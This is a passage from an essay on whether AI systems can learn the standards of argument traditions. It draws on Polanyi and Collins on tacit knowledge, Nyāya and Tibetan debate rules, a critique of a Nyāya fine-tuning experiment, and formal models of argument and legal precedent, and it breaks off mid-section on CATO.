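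Members of a tradition quarrel over whether someone has obeyed a rule, sometimes for centuries. But they need a good deal of agreement to do so. The schools of Hillel and Shammai disagreed about how many lamps to light, but agreed on how long the festival lasted and on what counted as lighting one more than the night before. The philosopher Claudine Verheggen, following Donald Davidson, holds that a speaker doesn't need to share a set of standards with others, but must have dealt with at least one other person, in a world they share, in a way that makes her aware that she could be mistaken. Verheggen is writing about language in general, but the idea fits MacIntyre's picture of a tradition rather well. Members can differ over standards and still belong to one argument, as long as they can correct one another.

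### Whether training does this for a machine

A student in a religious academy has seen a finite number of rulings, just as a language model has. The counting argument applies to both, so it can't show that machines must fail where people succeed. Whether a machine can succeed depends on whether its training supplies whatever makes people converge.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) looked for something like quus in real models. They gave models sums and compared the length of each sum with the longest numbers in that model's training. The models got nearly everything right within that range, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. Many of the six remedies they examined from earlier work extended the range, some by a lot, but none removed the sudden drop.

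That looks like a machine that learned to add numbers only up to a certain length. But it is evidence only about particular models and ways of training them. A few lines of ordinary code add numbers of any length, and a model that can write and run code can use them. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone was following a different rule, since a schoolchild who gets lost in a forty-digit sum still meant to add. Barman and colleagues anticipate this, and expect a real rule-follower to get worse gradually rather than suddenly as memory gives out. In arithmetic, they can tell how far a test lies from the training by counting digits. Someone designing a system for legal reasoning has no such measure, and would need practitioners to say whether a question about a new drug is a small or large step from the cases on wine.

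Some philosophers think that no amount of correct output would be enough for a machine to count as following a rule. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that a machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Barman and colleagues make a similar point about testing. A speaker answers to a community that keeps correcting her, whereas a model under test is compared only with a fixed record of past judgements.

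The objection is convincing against a model that its developers train once and then leave alone, but weaker against one they keep retraining on new corrections. Developers already ask people to compare a model's answers, and then train it towards the answers those people prefer. This at least loosely resembles the teaching that Wittgenstein describes. How well a model learns a tradition this way depends a lot on who compares the answers. If the reviewers know no Islamic law and like confident answers, the model will learn to agree with the reviewers.

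### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave cycling as one example. A rider who starts to fall steers into the fall. Polanyi worked out that, for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and memorising it would not stop a beginner from falling off.

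Polanyi thought that scholarship and science depend on skills of this sort. He called their rules maxims because, like Oakeshott's cookery book, they help only people who already have some practical grasp of the work. He compared a person's basic assumptions to a probe used to explore a hole. The person feels the walls through the probe and pays little attention to the pressure on her palm.

Flett, in *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Enquiry in Polanyian Perspective*, finds much the same view of learning in MacIntyre. In *Three Rival Versions of Moral Enquiry* (1990), MacIntyre compares joining a tradition to becoming an apprentice in a craft, where a beginner first has to trust a teacher about which habits to acquire. Flett argues that Polanyi explains why anyone would commit to a tradition in the first place, which MacIntyre does not. For Polanyi, people already rely on a framework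 before they can question anything, just as the hand relies on the probe. Polanyi also gives passion and a sense of beauty a large part in discovery, while MacIntyre writes mostly about which tradition is rationally superior. From this comparison, Flett warns that if one generation fails to keep up the skills a tradition stores, the next can no longer put the tradition's principles into practice.

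Flett is persuasive about apprenticeship, but he may overstate how much of a craft can't be put into words. Some of MacIntyre's apprentices later repair the craft's standards, and to do that they need to say, at least roughly, what the standards were. People would struggle to argue about a skill that nobody could describe at all. Polanyi's cyclist doesn't prove that such skills exist, because Polanyi stated the rule that she follows but can't state herself.

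### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, argues that Polanyi's term covers three different things:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is what people could describe but haven't. They may be keeping a secret, or it may not occur to them that a newcomer needs telling. A lot of what the laser builders had to learn in person was of this kind.
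- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is what a body can do without its owner being able to explain how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks that science can explain it in principle.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do. A person has to live among others to acquire it and keep it up to date. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, reports Collins's striking image of individuals as parasites on what their society knows.

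Collins holds that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius might manage it tomorrow. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, he argues that a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Jewish law calls for a similar judgement. Authorities sometimes allow a more lenient view when a household would otherwise suffer a considerable loss, and a loss that is considerable for one family may be trivial for another.

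Critics have objected to Collins's scheme on different grounds. *tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) argues that Collins confuses what people know with the processes they know about. The physics of a bicycle explains how it stays up, but does not state what the cyclist knows. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) objects that Collins treats bodily skill as merely requiring too much computation to carry out in time. It argues that the obstacle is structural and that no advance in recording or computing would remove it.

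Collins's most practical observation, which a designer can use without settling this dispute, is that all three kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to the person who has them and usually come mixed together. When a jurist says that one just has to know, she may mean a real skill, or a plain fact that no one has ever asked her to state.

### What a model can get from text

Knowledge that nobody can state may still be learnable. Collins's own example of collective knowledge is the rules of language, and language models learned to write fluent prose from text, without anyone giving them most of those rules. Collins could still be right that no one can write the rules out in full, but a designer can't infer from this that a model can't learn them.

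Language models may even help write the standards down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can find patterns in what experts do and turn them into concrete steps for novices. This could greatly reduce the need to interview experts. But the steps would still be a rule fitted to past decisions, so experts should test them on cases where other plausible rules would give different answers.

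It may also be possible to look inside a model. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which requires, roughly, that a single internal structure explain a whole family of a system's answers. Suppose a model correctly answers that Islamic law forbids wine, beer and whisky. If one internal state that tracks intoxication produces all three answers, the model will probably treat a new intoxicant the same way. If it memorised the answers separately, there is less reason to expect this. A designer can't distinguish these cases from the model's past answers, but might be able to by examining its inner workings. Kripke's sceptic would reply that a mechanism is finite too, and Wittgenstein observed that the parts of a machine can bend or melt. Examining the mechanism therefore can't provide certainty,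 but it gives the designer better evidence than the answers alone.

Some knowledge is hard to put in writing. Students of Qur'an recitation learn by imitating a teacher's voice, and written descriptions are a poor substitute, although recordings would help. A group's standards also change after its books are published. A model could read everything rabbis have written about what counts as considerable loss and still not know how serious a loss a ruined pot of meat would be for a particular family this winter. Collins has devised an imitation game to test how much of a group's collective knowledge an outsider has absorbed.

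### Sorting the standards

A designer can sort standards by trial, one at a time:

1. Ask several practitioners separately to state the standard, and press them on whatever they seem to take for granted. This should bring out most of the relational knowledge.
2. Invent cases on which plausible versions of the standard diverge, and have the practitioners decide them. Give only the written statement to some careful outsiders and have them decide the same cases. If their answers match, state the standard as a rule.
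3. If the practitioners agree with one another but the outsiders go wrong, collect worked examples, including near misses and mistakes along with their corrections. Show some of them to new outsiders and test them on the rest. If they now match the practitioners, show the standard to the system by example.
4. If the examples don't help enough, leave the judgement to living practitioners. The system can still explain what they would consider and tell the user whom to ask.

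Sometimes the practitioners will disagree with one another at the second step. If they recognise the disagreement as an old dispute, the designer should record each side's standard and sort it separately, because averaging the two would produce a standard that nobody holds.

The number of lamps for each night of Hanukkah could be written down as a rule. The principle that one should increase in holy matters is a maxim in Polanyi's sense. It probably wouldn't work as a rule, because an outsider couldn't tell whether it called for more lamps, larger ones or more expensive oil, so it needs examples. The skill of telling when a Persian poet means wine and when he means the love of God needs them too. Deciding whether a loss is considerable would probably be left to a rabbi who knows the household.

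The trials cover a finite number of cases, so a standard that passes may still fail on a case nobody thought of. Practitioners should repeat the trials with new cases, especially when something in the tradition has changed. They should also write the rule for when the system must hand a question over to them, because a designer who lacks their skill can't easily tell which cases require it.

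## Indian and Tibetan debate, where the rules were written down

Philosophers in India and monks in Tibet wrote down an unusual amount about how to argue. Their manuals list the parts an argument must have, the answers a debater may give and what counts as losing. If explicit rules can represent any tradition's standards of argument, they should be able to represent these. A short program can referee a beginners' debate from a Tibetan monastery. But the scholars who wrote the rules disagreed about some of them, and debaters must still make several of the hardest judgements themselves.

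### Smoke on the hill

The *Nyāya Sūtra* is the founding text of Nyāya, a Hindu school of philosophy that specialised in logic and the theory of knowledge. Estimates of its date run from the sixth century BCE to the second century CE. An argument in Nyāya has five members. In the stock example, a man sees smoke on a hill and wants to convince his companion that something is burning there:

1. Thesis: there is fire on the hill.
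2. Reason: because there is smoke.
3. Rule and example: wherever there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen.
4. Application: the hill has smoke of this kind.
5. Conclusion: so there is fire on the hill.

The fifth member repeats the first, and the fourth nearly repeats the second. This makes some sense in front of an audience, since the speaker announces what he will prove and later claims to have proved it. Other Indian schools thought fewer members were enough.

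The school recognised three kinds of debate. In *vāda*, both sides want to find the truth. In *jalpa*, each side defends a thesis, wants to win, and may use tricks. In *vitaṇḍā*, one side attacks without defending a thesis of its own. A standard example of a trick depends on the Sanskrit word *nava*, which means both "new" and "nine". One man says that a boy has a *nava* blanket, meaning a new one, and his opponent objects that the boy has only one blanket, not nine. A program that refereed debates would have to identify which kind was under way before it could decide whether to allow the objection.

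Nyāya also lists five kinds of faulty reason, which the hill can illustrate:

- An erratic reason also occurs where the property is missing. "There is fire on the hill because the hill is warm" fails because the sun warms hills too.
- A contradictory reason supports the opposite thesis, as when someone argues that the hill has no fire because it has smoke.
- A reason may leave the question where it was. If one side says there must be fire because nobody has shown otherwise, the other can say the same about there being no fire.
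- An unproved reason needs proof as much as the thesis does. What looks like smoke may be mist.
- A mistimed reason comes too late, such as smoke that somebody saw last week. (Commentators disagreed about exactly what this fault was.)

Using any of these is one of 22 "points of defeat", the faults that lose a debate. The table groups all 22 and lists what a program would need in order to detect them.

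| Kind of failure | Points of defeat | What a program would need |
|---|---|---|
| Changing position (6) | Giving away, shifting, contradicting or disowning the thesis; shifting the reason; departing from the tenets of one's own school | A record of earlier statements, and a list of the school's tenets |
| Not making sense (4) | Wandering off the subject; meaningless sounds; speech that nobody understands after three repetitions; unconnected words | A judgement of sense and relevance |
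| Bad form (4) | Members in the wrong order; a member missing; a superfluous reason or example; repetition | A template |
| Not responding (4) | Silence after the opponent has made his point three times; failing to understand; having no answer; pleading other business | A record of turns, and some judgement about excuses |
| Mishandling faults (3) | Meeting a charge by making the same charge back; letting a real fault pass; alleging a fault where there is none | Knowledge of which faults are real |
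| Bad evidence (1) | Using a faulty reason | Knowledge of the subject |

Ordinary code could check most of the points about form. Deciding whether a speaker has wandered off the subject is far harder, but the *Nyāya Sūtra* gives that point no more space than the others.

### What makes a reason good

Dignāga, a Buddhist philosopher who worked around 500 CE, replaced much of this with a compact test. A reason is good if it meets three conditions:

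1. The subject has the reason. (There is smoke on the hill.)
2. At least one similar case has it. (A kitchen with a fire in it has smoke.)
3. No dissimilar case has it. (No lake, and nothing else without fire, has smoke.)

Similar cases are things other than the subject that have the property to be proved, and dissimilar cases are things that lack it. Once the first condition holds, the reason may occur in all, some or none of the similar cases, and in all, some or none of the dissimilar ones. Dignāga classified all nine of the resulting combinations.

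| The reason occurs in | No dissimilar case | Some dissimilar cases | All dissimilar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All similar cases | Good | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Some similar cases | Good | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| No similar case | Inconclusive | Contradictory | Contradictory |

Smoke belongs in the left-hand column of the middle row. Indian logicians held that a red-hot iron ball has fire without smoke, so smoke occurs in only some of the similar cases, but it is still a valid reason to infer fire. A programmer could copy this table into code but would still need to know which cell a reason belongs in, and nobody has inspected every place without a fire. Seeing smoke and fire together in many kitchens would not settle the matter, because those cases also fit the rule that smoke means fire only in kitchens.

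Dharmakīrti, who built on Dignāga's work in the seventh century or somewhat earlier, had an answer to this. Hugon (2011), in *Philosophical argumentation in the Tibetan Buddhist tradition*, explains that in Dharmakīrti's model of inference, the reason must qualify the subject and must be related to the property by causality or identity. The relation guarantees "pervasion", which means that everything with the reason has the property. Smoke guarantees fire because fire produces it, and being an oak guarantees being a tree because an oak is a kind of tree. So a system should store the relation that justifies a rule along with the rule itself, so that it can tell a real pervasion from a run of coincidences. It is less clear what would justify a religious rule such as "whatever intoxicates is forbidden", since intoxication does not cause a prohibition, and being intoxicating is not a way of being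 forbidden. Dharmakīrti's logic could apply such a rule to a new drink, but the rule would have to come from elsewhere.

The Tibetan philosopher Phya pa (1109–1169) went further and asked how much of a proof the speaker should state. According to Hugon, he made the answer depend on what the listener knows. For each of the two parts, the speaker says nothing if the listener already has it in mind, reminds him if he has forgotten it, and proves it if he has never known it. If the companion can see the smoke but has forgotten that smoke means fire, the speaker should state only the rule. Phya pa derived eight kinds of proof statement in this way, some differing only in whether the speaker puts the rule positively ("where there is smoke there is fire") or in reverse ("where there is no fire there is no smoke").

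This would be a good rule for a chatbot and easy to program, but the program would still have to determine what the user knows. Phya pa also held that a proof statement only directs the listener to the evidence, and that the listener has to make the inference himself to gain knowledge.

### The three answers

Monks of the Geluk school, which has dominated Tibetan Buddhism since the seventeenth century, still debate in monastery courtyards. The defender sits and answers questions from a standing challenger, who claps his hands and stamps his left foot at the end of each one. In *Tibetan Buddhist Debate*, Perdue distinguishes two kinds of argument that they use, syllogisms and consequences. A speaker who states a syllogism, such as "sound is impermanent because it is a product", vouches for it. Most courtyard debate consists of consequences. A consequence has the same form as a syllogism, but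 the challenger claims only that it follows from what the defender has said, and he may think the conclusion absurd.

To a consequence of the form "S is P, because it is R", the defender may reply:

- "I accept it", which accepts the argument and its conclusion.
- "The reason is not established", which denies that S is R.
- "There is no pervasion", which denies that whatever is R is P.

The list of permitted answers is short because the argument has only two premises. A defender who denies neither has no ground left for refusing the conclusion. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue, the Tortoise grants the premises but still declines to draw the conclusion, and Achilles keeps trying to supply the missing step by writing it down as another premise. The debate rules supply that step, so the Tortoise would have no permitted answer.

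This list has variants. *Who Deserves to Be Punished During a Formal Debate* (Jamtsho, 2026) describes four answers in the tradition of Sa skya Paṇḍita (1182–1251), one of Tibet's most influential scholars. The extra answer, "contradictory", means the reason is incompatible with the property. Such a reason also lacks pervasion, so a program with three answers could still run the debate, but it would lose some information about what was wrong with the argument.

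The defender tries to stay consistent. When he contradicts something he said earlier, the challenger shouts "Tsa!", meaning that the earlier claim is finished. If the defender contradicts his original thesis, the challenger shouts it three times.

### Is every colour red?

Beginners start with colours. *The Beginning Reasoning Methods*, neoshakya's translation of a primer with commentary, explains that colour comes first because it is the easiest thing to see. In a standard exercise, the defender holds that every colour is red, and the challenger brings up a white conch, the shell that monks blow at ceremonies.

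The table shows one way the debate can go. A program would store the defender's commitments as a numbered list, add to it after each answer, and compare the new entries with the old ones. If it found a contradiction, it would strike out the earlier claim.

| Challenger | Defender | Defender's commitments after the answer | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is every colour red? | Yes. | (1) Every colour is red. | None |
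| The colour of a white conch is red, because it is a colour. | I accept it. | (1), (2) The conch's colour is a colour, (3) The conch's colour is red. | None |
| The colour of a white conch is not red, because it is white. | There is no pervasion. | (1), (2), (3), (4) Something white is red. | None |
| Nothing white is red, because white and red exclude each other. | I accept it. | (1), (2), (3), (4), (5) White and red exclude each other, (6) Nothing white is red. | **4 and 6.** "Tsa!" Strike out 4. |
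| The colour of a white conch is not red, because it is white. | I accept it. | (1), (2), (3), (5), (6), (7) The conch's colour is white, (8) The conch's colour is not red. | **3 and 8.** "Tsa!" Strike out 3. |
| Not every colour is red, because the conch's colour is a colour and is not red. | I accept it. | (1), (2), (5), (6), (7), (8), (9) Not every colour is red. | **1 and 9.** "Tsa!" three times. The thesis is lost. |

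The defender had little choice in how to answer the first consequence. He would have denied his own thesis that every colour is red by answering "no pervasion", or that the colour of a conch is a colour by answering "reason not established".

The wording of the subject also matters. The challenger asks about the *colour* of a white conch because the conch is a shell. If he had asked about the conch, the defender could have replied that the reason was not established, since a shell isn't a colour. neoshakya makes the same point about vases, which are classed as shapes whatever colour they are painted. A program that treated "white conch" and "the colour of a white conch" as identical would let the challenger win with a bad argument.

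The program could referee this whole exchange without knowing anything about colours. It never has to decide whether white and red exclude each other, because the defender accepted that they do. All it needs is the form of a consequence, the effect of each answer and a test for contradiction. That makes courtyard debate about as favourable to explicit encoding as a living tradition is likely to get. (Computer scientists have more general mathematical models of such exchanges.)

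A program that drew out implications would have detected the contradiction one step sooner, when the defender agreed that the conch's colour was not red. That agreement, together with his admission that it was a colour, conflicted with his thesis. But drawing out implications is the challenger's job, so a program meant to train challengers should probably not report a contradiction until a challenger has drawn it out.

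A stubborn defender is a more serious problem. Suppose he answers "reason not established" when the challenger says that white and red exclude each other. He now holds that every colour is red and that some red things are white, which is silly but consistent, so he can keep defending it. Dreyfus (2003), who trained as a monk for many years and was the first Westerner to earn the highest Geluk degree, says in *Tibetan Monastic Education* that the challenger tries to make the defender contradict either himself or common sense. A defender who defies common sense can expect ridicule from the audience, but there are no formal criteria for what is ridiculous. The outcome can be decided formally only if he directly contradicts himself, and listeners often disagree about other cases.

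### Who can lose a debate

The rules for losing a debate changed several times. The *Nyāya Sūtra* listed 22 points of defeat. Hugon explains that Dharmakīrti replaced this case-by-case list with a general rule and redefined the purpose of debate as investigating the truth. He also ruled out verbal tricks, so a debater who overcame his opponent by deceit had not won, and the opponent had not lost.

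Jamtsho compares two Tibetans who inherited this system and disagreed about it. mTshur ston (about 1150–1210) listed sixteen points of defeat, while his student Sa skya Paṇḍita allowed only four.

| Who loses | mTshur ston | Sa skya Paṇḍita |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Commits to no thesis when asked; commits to an unsuitable thesis; commits to one that does not fit the context; gives no reason; gives something that is not a reason; gives a proof that does not fit the context | Leaves out part of the proof; states something that is not part of it |
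| Challenger | Agrees to ask and then does not; asks an unsuitable question; asks one that does not fit the context; states no fault; states a fault that is not one; states a fault that does not fit the context | Does not state the fault; states a fault that is not one |
| Arbiter | Gives no judgement when the debaters disagree; judges wrongly; gives a judgement that does not fit the context | Cannot lose |
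| Any of the three | Does not pay attention | No such point |

Sa skya Paṇḍita rejected the longer list, arguing that the four already cover every real defeat on it and that anything they don't cover isn't a defeat. This argument assumes that the four are complete, which was the point in dispute.

The arbiter is the clearest case. mTshur ston admitted that the treatises did not seem to mention any way for an arbiter to lose, but he added three. Sa skya Paṇḍita replied that defeating the arbiter would have absurd results. As Jamtsho reconstructs the argument, someone would have to judge the arbiter, someone else would have to judge that person, and no verdict would ever be final. Jamtsho then asks why an arbiter who took on the job and did it badly should escape censure altogether. That seems a fair objection. The regress shows that someone must have the last word on who won the debate, but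 others could still say later that he got it wrong.

The two men also disagreed about who may change the rules. Sa skya Paṇḍita wanted everything in logic to come, explicitly or by implication, from authoritative Indian sources, and he condemned anything else as self-invention. mTshur ston was willing to add to those sources and sometimes to reject Dharmakīrti's own arguments. Sa skya Paṇḍita compared people who claimed to follow Dharmakīrti while refuting him to forest monkeys who "scatter excrement on the trees". Yet Dharmakīrti had himself rejected a longer list of defeats, so his faithful followers were following someone who had changed the rules. MacIntyre thought a living tradition would have this sort of argument, since it concerns the tradition's standards and the authority to revise them.

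A program that hard-codes a single list of points of defeat has therefore taken a side. If its arbiter can never be at fault, it follows Sa skya Paṇḍita. A better design would store each author's list separately from the main code, under the author's name, and run the same debate under each list. Where the verdicts differ, the program should report each one. If the arbiter is itself an AI system, mTshur ston's three faults (giving no judgement, judging wrongly and judging out of context) would be sensible first things to test for, and Sa skya Paṇḍita's scheme has nowhere to record them.

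### Training a model on the form

All of this concerns conventional programs. Sathish (2026), in *Pramana*, a paper from April of that year, tried to train language models to reason in Nyāya's way. *Pramāṇa* is the Sanskrit word for a means of knowledge. Sathish wrote example solutions to logic puzzles, each in six phases:

1. Classify the doubt that the puzzle raises.
2. List the evidence under Nyāya's four sources of knowledge: perception, inference, comparison and testimony.
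3. Argue in five members, with a rule of the form "wherever X, there is Y".
4. Assume the opposite of the conclusion and look for a contradiction.
5. Check for the five faulty reasons.
6. State whether the answer is knowledge or still a hypothesis.

Sathish first fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama, with three billion parameters, on 20 examples, and then a DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters on 55. Each run took less than twenty minutes and cost under a dollar. In the headline result, the second model solved all ten test puzzles but put only four of its answers in the required form. Sathish concludes that the model had learned the content of Nyāya reasoning better than its format.

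The evidence for that conclusion is weak, starting with the perfect score. The paper's breakdown by type of puzzle gives the second model only four correct answers out of ten: two out of two on sets, one out of two on chains of deduction, one out of three on matching people to things, and none of the other three. The margin of error also fits four answers better than ten. By a common method (the Wilson interval), the lower end of a 95 per cent interval for *n* correct answers out of *n* is *n* / (*n* + 1.96²), which is about 0.72 for ten out of ten. The paper prints 0.51, the figure for four out of four. The perfect score probably covers only the four answers that had the right form.

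The effect of the fine-tuning is also unclear. In a side-by-side comparison, the original DeepSeek model and the fine-tuned one both got 40 per cent of the answers right. Sathish had cut off the models' output early in that test, so neither produced a complete six-phase answer, and the comparison can't show whether training improved the form of the answers either. At least two of the ten test puzzles came from the set of 20 written for the first stage, though Sathish may have held those two back from training.

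Larger tests could fix these problems, but they would not make the puzzles more like a tradition's questions. In a typical puzzle, Alice, Bob and Carol have one pet each, and the solver must work out who has which. None of the puzzles is ethical or religious, and none has two sides. In one sample argument, the thesis is that Bob has the dog, the reason is that the puzzle assigns it to him, and the rule is roughly that wherever a puzzle assigns something to someone, that person has it. This argument has all five members, but the rule adds almost nothing, because anyone who accepted the reason would accept the thesis without it. The companion looking at the hill, however, does need to be told, or reminded, that smoke means fire.

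Sathish assembled the six phases from Nyāya concepts, some of which changed meaning in the process. Facts stated in the puzzle, such as those about Bob's dog, count as perception, although nobody perceives them. In Nyāya, testimony means learning something from a reliable speaker's words, but Sathish uses the term for laws of logic. The scheme also drops the opponent, so the model looks for faults in its own argument. Two of the second model's ten answers left out the check for faulty reasons. Sathish plans to try debates between several models later, which would be closer to the original.

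The paper also confuses the history, describing Navya-Nyāya as 2,500 years old. The name means "new Nyāya", and the school's central work, by Gaṅgeśa, dates from the fourteenth century. The five members and the 22 points of defeat belong to the much older *Nyāya Sūtra*. The experiment also gave the model two versions of the list of five faulty reasons as if they were one, though logicians revised that list over many centuries. The worked examples use the *Nyāya Sūtra*'s names, while the template in the model's instructions uses a later list, which replaces the last three with "unproved", "counterbalanced" and "overridden by other evidence".

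The experiment suggests that a small model can learn the headings of an unfamiliar style of argument with little training, but then use them unreliably. Both models were far weaker than today's best, which would probably follow the template with little trouble. Sathish also proposes forcing the model's output into a valid structure, which would correct the form without further training. It would not settle whether the rule in the third member is a good one.

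### What the rules leave to the debaters

The challenger had to think of the conch himself. A question about the colour of a ruby would have been just as well-formed, but it would not have helped him refute the thesis. He had to see that a white thing would be a counterexample, and that the defender would find it hard to deny that the conch was white. The rules also don't determine which theses are worth debating. "Every colour is red" is useful to a beginner because it is obviously false, but a monastery that debated nothing else would train its scholars poorly.

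Relevance is a similar problem. Five of mTshur ston's sixteen points consist of saying something that doesn't fit the context, whether a thesis, proof, question, fault or judgement. A program can store all five as rules, but it can't apply them unless it can tell what fits. For an outsider, they are closer to maxims, in Polanyi's sense, than to rules. Sa skya Paṇḍita's shorter list has the same problem, because someone still has to decide what is part of a proof.

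A good challenger also plans ahead. Dreyfus describes him starting in a low voice, bent respectfully towards the defender, and collecting harmless-looking admissions. Once he has enough, he wraps his robe around his waist, stands up straight and starts clapping loudly. The written rules permit each of these questions but don't specify which to ask first. A good defender can get out of a hopeless position by drawing a new distinction. In an example from neoshakya's commentary, the primer classes the colour of clouds as a secondary colour, and a student objects that a white cloud is plainly white, which is a primary colour. The reply separates the white that appears on a cloud from "cloud" as a kind of colour, which is a mixture of light and dark. A program with a fixed vocabulary would have had only one entry for the cloud's colour, so it would have recorded a contradiction.

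Some of this skill is recorded in written examples. Geluk colleges have their own debate manuals. *Debate Manuals (Yig cha) in dGe lugs Monastic Colleges* explains that the manuals' authors wrote debates that trained readers could easily memorise for the courtyard, and must have taken some of them from debates they had heard there. Perdue (1992), in *Debate in Tibetan Buddhism*, translates one of the beginners' textbooks. A designer could store such debates as cases alongside the rules, and a language model might learn from them which questions tend to work. Monks spend many years learning this, mostly by debating one another.

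The written rules can also differ from what good debaters do. Buddhist logic forbids using a quotation to prove something that one can establish another way, but Dreyfus reports that monks break this rule all the time. A challenger who can't prove his definition of compassion by argument may quote Tsongkhapa, the founder of the Geluk school, and the others will allow it. They won't allow "because my teacher said so", which amounts to admitting that one can't think for oneself. Scholars disagree about how much a quotation is worth. Those who see debate mainly as a way of absorbing the great texts consider it legitimate, while those who see debate as inquiry regard it as a sign of a weak position. The defender can often explain the quotation away. A designer who worked only from the logic books would build a referee that stopped the debate over quotations the monks accept.

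## Formal models of argument and precedent

A program that referees a Tibetan debate can detect when a defender has contradicted himself, but it can't determine who is ahead if there is no contradiction. Computer scientists have built more general models of argument, including several for case law. A program can use these to work out which arguments withstand the objections to them and which decisions earlier cases leave open, but someone must first supply the arguments, the values and the relevant facts.

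### Arguments and attacks

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, wanted to make precise an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". He reduced a dispute to a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, leaving out what the arguments are about.

Suppose the two men looking at the hill have three arguments between them:

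- A: There is fire on the hill, because there is smoke.
- B: That is mist, not smoke.
- C: It is noon in the dry season, when there is no mist.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. In Dung's terms, an argument is acceptable relative to a set of arguments if the set attacks everything that attacks it. The arguments that a cautious reasoner should accept form the "grounded extension". To find it, a program starts with nothing and keeps adding whatever is acceptable relative to what it already has:

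1. Relative to the empty set, only C is acceptable, because nothing attacks it. The set becomes {C}.
2. C attacks B, the only attacker of A, so A is now acceptable too. The set becomes {A, C}.
3. Nothing else qualifies. B stays out, because nothing in the set attacks C.

The grounded extension is {A, C}, so the men should believe there is a fire. If one of them then adds argument D, that it rained heavily this morning, and D attacks C, the same procedure gives {B, D}, and they should no longer believe there is a fire. *An Interleaving Semantics of the Timed Concurrent Language for Argumentation* (Bistarelli, Meo and Taticchi, 2023) presents a programming language for disputes that develop like this. Several programs can add or remove arguments and attacks in a shared store, and check at any time whether a given argument stands. A store of arguments suits a living tradition better than a store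 of conclusions, because a conclusion changes as soon as someone finds a good reply.

The household with oil for two lights has one argument for lighting a single lamp and another for lighting both. Each argument attacks the other, so the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defined "preferred extensions", which are the largest sets of arguments whose members don't attack each other and that answer every attack from outside. Here there are two, one containing each argument. A program can therefore accurately report that the household has two defensible positions, but this doesn't settle how many lamps to light.

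### Ranking the values

To choose between such positions, Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* labels each argument with the value it promotes, which Dung had left out. An attack succeeds unless the argument under attack promotes a higher-ranking value than its attacker does. Suppose one person wants to raise income tax because it promotes equality, while another objects that society should reward enterprise. Each can admit that the other has a point and still not give way, because they rank the two values differently.

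His main example comes from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that wasn't his fault. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and uses some of hers. Bench-Capon begins with four arguments:

1. Hal was justified, because a person may use someone else's property to save his life. (Life)
2. Someone who infringes another person's property rights should compensate her. (Property)
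3. Hal should be able to take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty. (Life)
4. The law does not accept even starvation as a defence against theft. (Property)

| Attack | If life ranks higher | If property ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 attacks 1 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 3 attacks 2 | Succeeds | Fails |
| 4 attacks 3 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 1 attacks 4 | Succeeds | Fails |
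| **Arguments that survive** | **1 and 3** | **2 and 4** |

The arguments and attacks are the same in both columns, but only one ranking allows Hal to take the insulin without paying.

Bench-Capon then adds two more arguments, both about life. Argument 5, which attacks 1, is that Hal has endangered Carla, who may need the insulin herself. Argument 2 attacks 5, since Hal can compensate her by replacing what he used. Argument 6, which attacks 3 and is attacked by 1, is that nobody may save his own life by endangering someone else's. Arguments 2, 4 and 6 now survive whichever value ranks higher, so Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it. Bench-Capon calls such arguments "objectively acceptable", and they may allow people who will never agree about values to agree about a case.

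That agreement depends on which arguments are in the graph. If Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin, argument 5 no longer applies and the outcome again depends on the ranking. Labelling the arguments also requires judgement. Argument 2 is labelled a property argument, but when it is used against argument 5, its purpose is to protect Carla's life.

Researchers call a ranking of values an "audience", and *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) studies how to combine several audiences. For a tradition with several schools, it would usually be better to evaluate the graph once for each school, as with the rival lists of points of defeat.

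### Arguing from cases

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, courts have to follow or distinguish the earlier decisions that bind them. Those decisions show how judges weighed competing considerations. Two early programs, Kevin Ashley's HYPO and Vincent Aleven's CATO, generated arguments from such decisions in disputes over trade secrets. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) credits HYPO with comparing cases by their legally important facts and exploring hypothetical cases. HYPO's facts could vary by degree; for example, a secret might have been heard by few or many outsiders. CATO, which Aleven designed for teaching law students, simplified such facts into factors that a case either had or lacked, each favouring one side. It also arranged these factors in a hierarchy, so that several could support the same broader legal concern.

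*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes the three turns of an argument in CATO. Suppose a company is suing a former partner for using its secret recipe. The company kept the recipe in a safe and the partner knew it was confidential, but the company had also shared it with some outsiders.

- **Citing.** The company cites a case that it resembles. There, too, the plaintiff had taken security measures and told outsiders, and it won.
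- **Distinguishing.** The partner replies that the defendant in that case had signed an agreement not to disclose the secret, while he signed nothing.
- **Giving a counterexample.** He could instead cite a case that is at least as close to the present one but went the other way. In this one, the plaintiff had also taken security measures and told outsiders, and it lost.
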